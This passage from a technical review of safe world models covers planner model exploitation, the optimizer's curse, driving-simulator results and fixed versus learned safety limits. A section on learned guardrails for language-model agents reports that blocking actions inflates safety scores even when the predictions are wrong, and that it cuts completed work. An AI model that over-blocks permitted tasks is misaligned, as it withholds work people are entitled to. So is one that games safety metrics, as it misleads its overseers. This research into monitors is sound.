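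*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) treats rare, extremely unsafe runs as a separate problem from overall safety during training. It calculates each policy update from a slightly worse version of the policy, which gives more weight to unsafe actions that the agent rarely takes. In simulation, this reduced the total number of failures and made extremely unsafe episodes less common.

The October 2026 review *Towards Safe World Models* treats the wrong form of constraint as an error separate from any error in the model. If people need every run to be safe, an agent with a limit on average cost can still have unsafe runs, even when it predicts that average perfectly.

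### Model exploitation

A planner tends to pick plans whose danger its model underestimates. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, calls the general problem *model exploitation*, in which a policy uses transitions that the model predicts incorrectly to get high predicted returns that do not carry over to the real environment.

For example, suppose the cost limit is 25 and every available plan has a true cost of 30. The model's prediction errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3. The planner accepts any plan with a predicted cost of at most 25, or at most 19 if it keeps a margin of two standard deviations.

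| Plans compared | Chance that at least one passes, no margin | Chance that at least one passes, margin of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 71% |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but the agent becomes less safe as it searches more. The margin helps a great deal, but it also fails if the search is long enough. In practice, the model tends to make similar errors about similar plans, so 10,000 plans give fewer than 10,000 independent chances for error. Planners do search a lot, though. The driving system in *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores 270 candidate plans ten times a second.

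Qu and colleagues give a short proof that the bias does not depend on the bell curve. Let J(a) be the model's score for plan a, J\*(a) its true score, and e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a) the model's error. The planner chooses the plan â with the highest J, while a\* is the plan that is really best. Since J(â) ≥ J(a\*), subtracting J\*(â) from both sides gives

e(â) ≥ e(a\*) + [J\*(a\*) − J\*(â)].

If the model is right on average about every fixed plan, e(a\*) averages zero. The term in brackets is never negative, so on average the planner overrates the plan it chooses by at least the value it loses by not choosing the best one. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

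A model's average accuracy on test data therefore overstates how safe its planner will be. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a model's uncertainty estimates can likewise be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on the plans a planner selects. An agent that loosens its constraint wherever σ is small faces an additional risk, because its search will also favour plans for which σ is too low.

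Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality. The paper proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, this is essentially unavoidable when the agent can vary its policy continuously, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or all policies score the same. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

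The paper also derives how large such a reversal can be. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the model puts at most a share p of the probability on the wrong next states, and the agent effectively looks H = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Rearranged, the paper's formula for a reversal of size ε is

ε ≤ H(H − 1) / (1/p + H − 1).

The same formula applies to total cost. The table shows the result for a very accurate model, with p = 0.001.

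| Effective steps ahead, H | Largest possible total cost | Largest possible reversal, ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

With H = 100, the model could rate policy A almost 9 units safer than policy B when B is really almost 9 units safer than A. These are worst cases, and a typical model with the same p may do much better, but they are still a good reason to trust a model more over ten steps than over a thousand.

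### Evidence from simulated driving

Qu and colleagues tested their system in November 2026 in CARLA, a driving simulator. They began with a policy that copies an expert driver, then added a planner that searches for better actions in a learned model. Next they added a penalty for predicted collision risk. Finally they let the car practise for a million steps, about 28 hours of driving, and refitted parts of the model to the resulting data. Each version drove 76 routes three times. The figures are events per 100 kilometres.

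| Version | Vehicle collisions | Pedestrian collisions | Red lights run | Stop signs run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert | 27.9 | 19.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Planner | 31.7 | 20.6 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Planner with risk penalty | 28.3 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| The same, predicted motion refitted | 22.7 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| The same, reward and risk predictions refitted too | 20.6 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

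The planner ran more than four times as many red lights and 16 times as many stop signs as the policy it was supposed to improve on. Model exploitation could explain this, but the planner may instead have predicted the violations correctly and given them too little weight. It also got stuck in traffic about half as often, so it may simply have driven more aggressively.

Refitting the model after practice corrects it in the situations the planner gets itself into. This brought red-light violations back to the level of the copied expert, which suggests that the planner's exploitation of model errors was at least part of the reason they had risen. The overall driving score did not improve in the two towns where the car had never practised. The practice took place in a simulator and included collisions, so a car on a public road could not correct its model the same way.

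### Harms missing from the cost function

If a delivery robot's cost function counts collisions but not blocked fire exits, the robot can correctly predict that it will block a fire exit and still assign that outcome zero cost. More data cannot help, because the prediction is already right. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes this omission from an underestimated cost, where designers have listed the harm but the model predicts too little of it. Better predictions can fix an underestimated cost, but a person has to add an omitted harm to the cost function. According to Sifakis, a model of the world can predict "what might happen" but cannot by itself determine what the agent should do.

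Loosening a constraint can make an omitted harm more likely. The car in the earlier example kept an extra 8.5 metres of distance on a familiar road because its estimate of grip was uncertain. That distance also left room for a child who might run out from behind a parked van, even if the cost function did not include children. The car's σ measured uncertainty about friction and did not reflect hazards its designers had left out, so once the car had learned the grip, it cut the margin to 0.8 metres and lost this accidental protection.

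A learned model may also discard the information needed to add a cost for the harm later. Models that work from camera images compress each image, and *Towards Safe World Models* notes that a detail with no bearing on reward may still matter for safety. If the robot's compressed state does not record which doors are fire exits, a new cost for blocking them cannot be computed from that state. The filter by Agrawal and colleagues partly addresses this, because a user can specify a new failure with a picture, without retraining. Somebody still has to think of the failure first, and the model has to represent what distinguishes it from an ordinary scene.

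Even for a listed harm, a model can predict motion well without recognising danger. In the driving experiment, refitting only the motion predictions did not reduce pedestrian collisions. Collisions fell to 8.8 per 100 kilometres when Qu and colleagues also refitted the reward and collision-risk predictions, although the rates varied by about 3 between repetitions.

Similar problems appear when a learned world model decides which actions a language-model agent may take, such as deleting files or sending messages. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict the risk of each proposed action and to pass, hold or block it, with thresholds set by conformal prediction on safe runs. On new cases from the benchmark that supplied its training data, it caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the same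 thresholds caught 76.9% and raised false alarms on 29.4%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used language models as the world models. When predictions could block actions, safety scores on digital office tasks rose for all four agents tested, but three completed less of their work, and the agents used about six times as much text on average. On household tasks, only one of the four completed more tasks safely. The predictors often missed risks several steps ahead, though their overall accuracy stayed high because most steps are harmless. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately inverted the predictions for one agent, its safety score rose to 90 out of 100 and its task completion fell to 14, which shows that blocking actions can raise the safety score even when the predictions are wrong. Omitted harms matter here too. An analysis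 of failures in *SafePred* (2026), a similar guardrail, found that its performance was limited by the quality of its reasoning and its written safety policy.

### The case for limits that never move

Some limits could stay fixed whatever the model predicts. The case for this is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, such as a death, because several of the methods above, including the adaptive penalty, adjust only after a mistake.

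A fixed limit can also reduce the harm when a learned margin is wrong. The car that met an unexpected slippery patch at 10 metres per second hit the obstacle at about 5. With a fixed speed cap of 5 metres per second and the same error in its friction estimate, it would have hit at about 2.6, with about a quarter of the energy. But the cap makes every journey take at least twice as long as it would at 10 metres per second, including the many on which the model is right.

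Fixed limits are also easier to audit. An inspector can check a speed cap by reading one number and driving the car. To check a learned margin, the inspector would have to examine the data, the model and the multiplier β, and repeat this after every update. Sifakis argues that people trust traditional engineered systems because of evidence from verification, testing and known operating limits, while systems that learn from data are opaque. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that retraining can also damage abilities a model already had, so an old test result may not apply to the new version, whereas a cap enforced by separate hardware is unaffected by retraining.

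Separation also matters because a planner and its safety check can share an error. Suppose the planner's model misjudges one situation in 1,000, and so does the check. If their errors are independent, both fail in one situation in a million. If the check uses the planner's model, they can both fail in one in 1,000, and model exploitation makes these failures more frequent by steering the planner towards those situations.

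A safety filter can corrupt the model it relies on. Suppose a car's driving policy outputs "accelerate", but the filter brakes instead and the car stops safely. If the log pairs the proposed action with the outcome, the model learns that accelerating stops the car. *Towards Safe World Models* warns about such records, and the remedy is to log the action the car took. A fixed limit outside the learning system would still apply before anyone found the mistake.

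The reply to these arguments is that a fixed limit also rests on a model, usually an unstated one. If engineers require a car travelling at 20 metres per second to stay at least 50 metres from any obstacle, they are in effect assuming that it can always brake at 4 metres per second squared or better, since 20² / (2 × 4) = 50. On ice, where it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres. The rule has no σ to indicate that conditions have changed, and the limit stays at 50 metres however much the car drives on ice.

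Qu and colleagues found such an assumption in their own system. In recorded driving, hard braking often comes just before a crash, so a network can wrongly learn that braking causes crashes. To prevent this, they trained their risk predictor to follow a fixed rule that braking harder never raises the risk. In a second simulator, the cars behind followed recorded journeys without reacting to the car in front, so slowing down could cause a rear-end collision. The researchers therefore switched the rule off there while the car practised. A fixed limit can also be stricter than safety requires, as some were in the cooling project with Trane.

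Fixed limits therefore differ in how much they assume. A speed cap bounds the energy of a crash on any road, but a fixed distance protects only on roads with enough grip. Engineers can also state the assumption explicitly and let the learned model tighten the limit but never loosen it. The car would then keep 50 metres or the model's worst-case stopping distance, whichever is longer. On a familiar dry road, where the model's distance is only 31 metres, the car would stay 19 metres farther back than the model requires. On ice that the model identifies correctly, it would keep the full 100 metres. If the model misclassified the ice as dry road, the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, compared with nearly 17 under the model alone.
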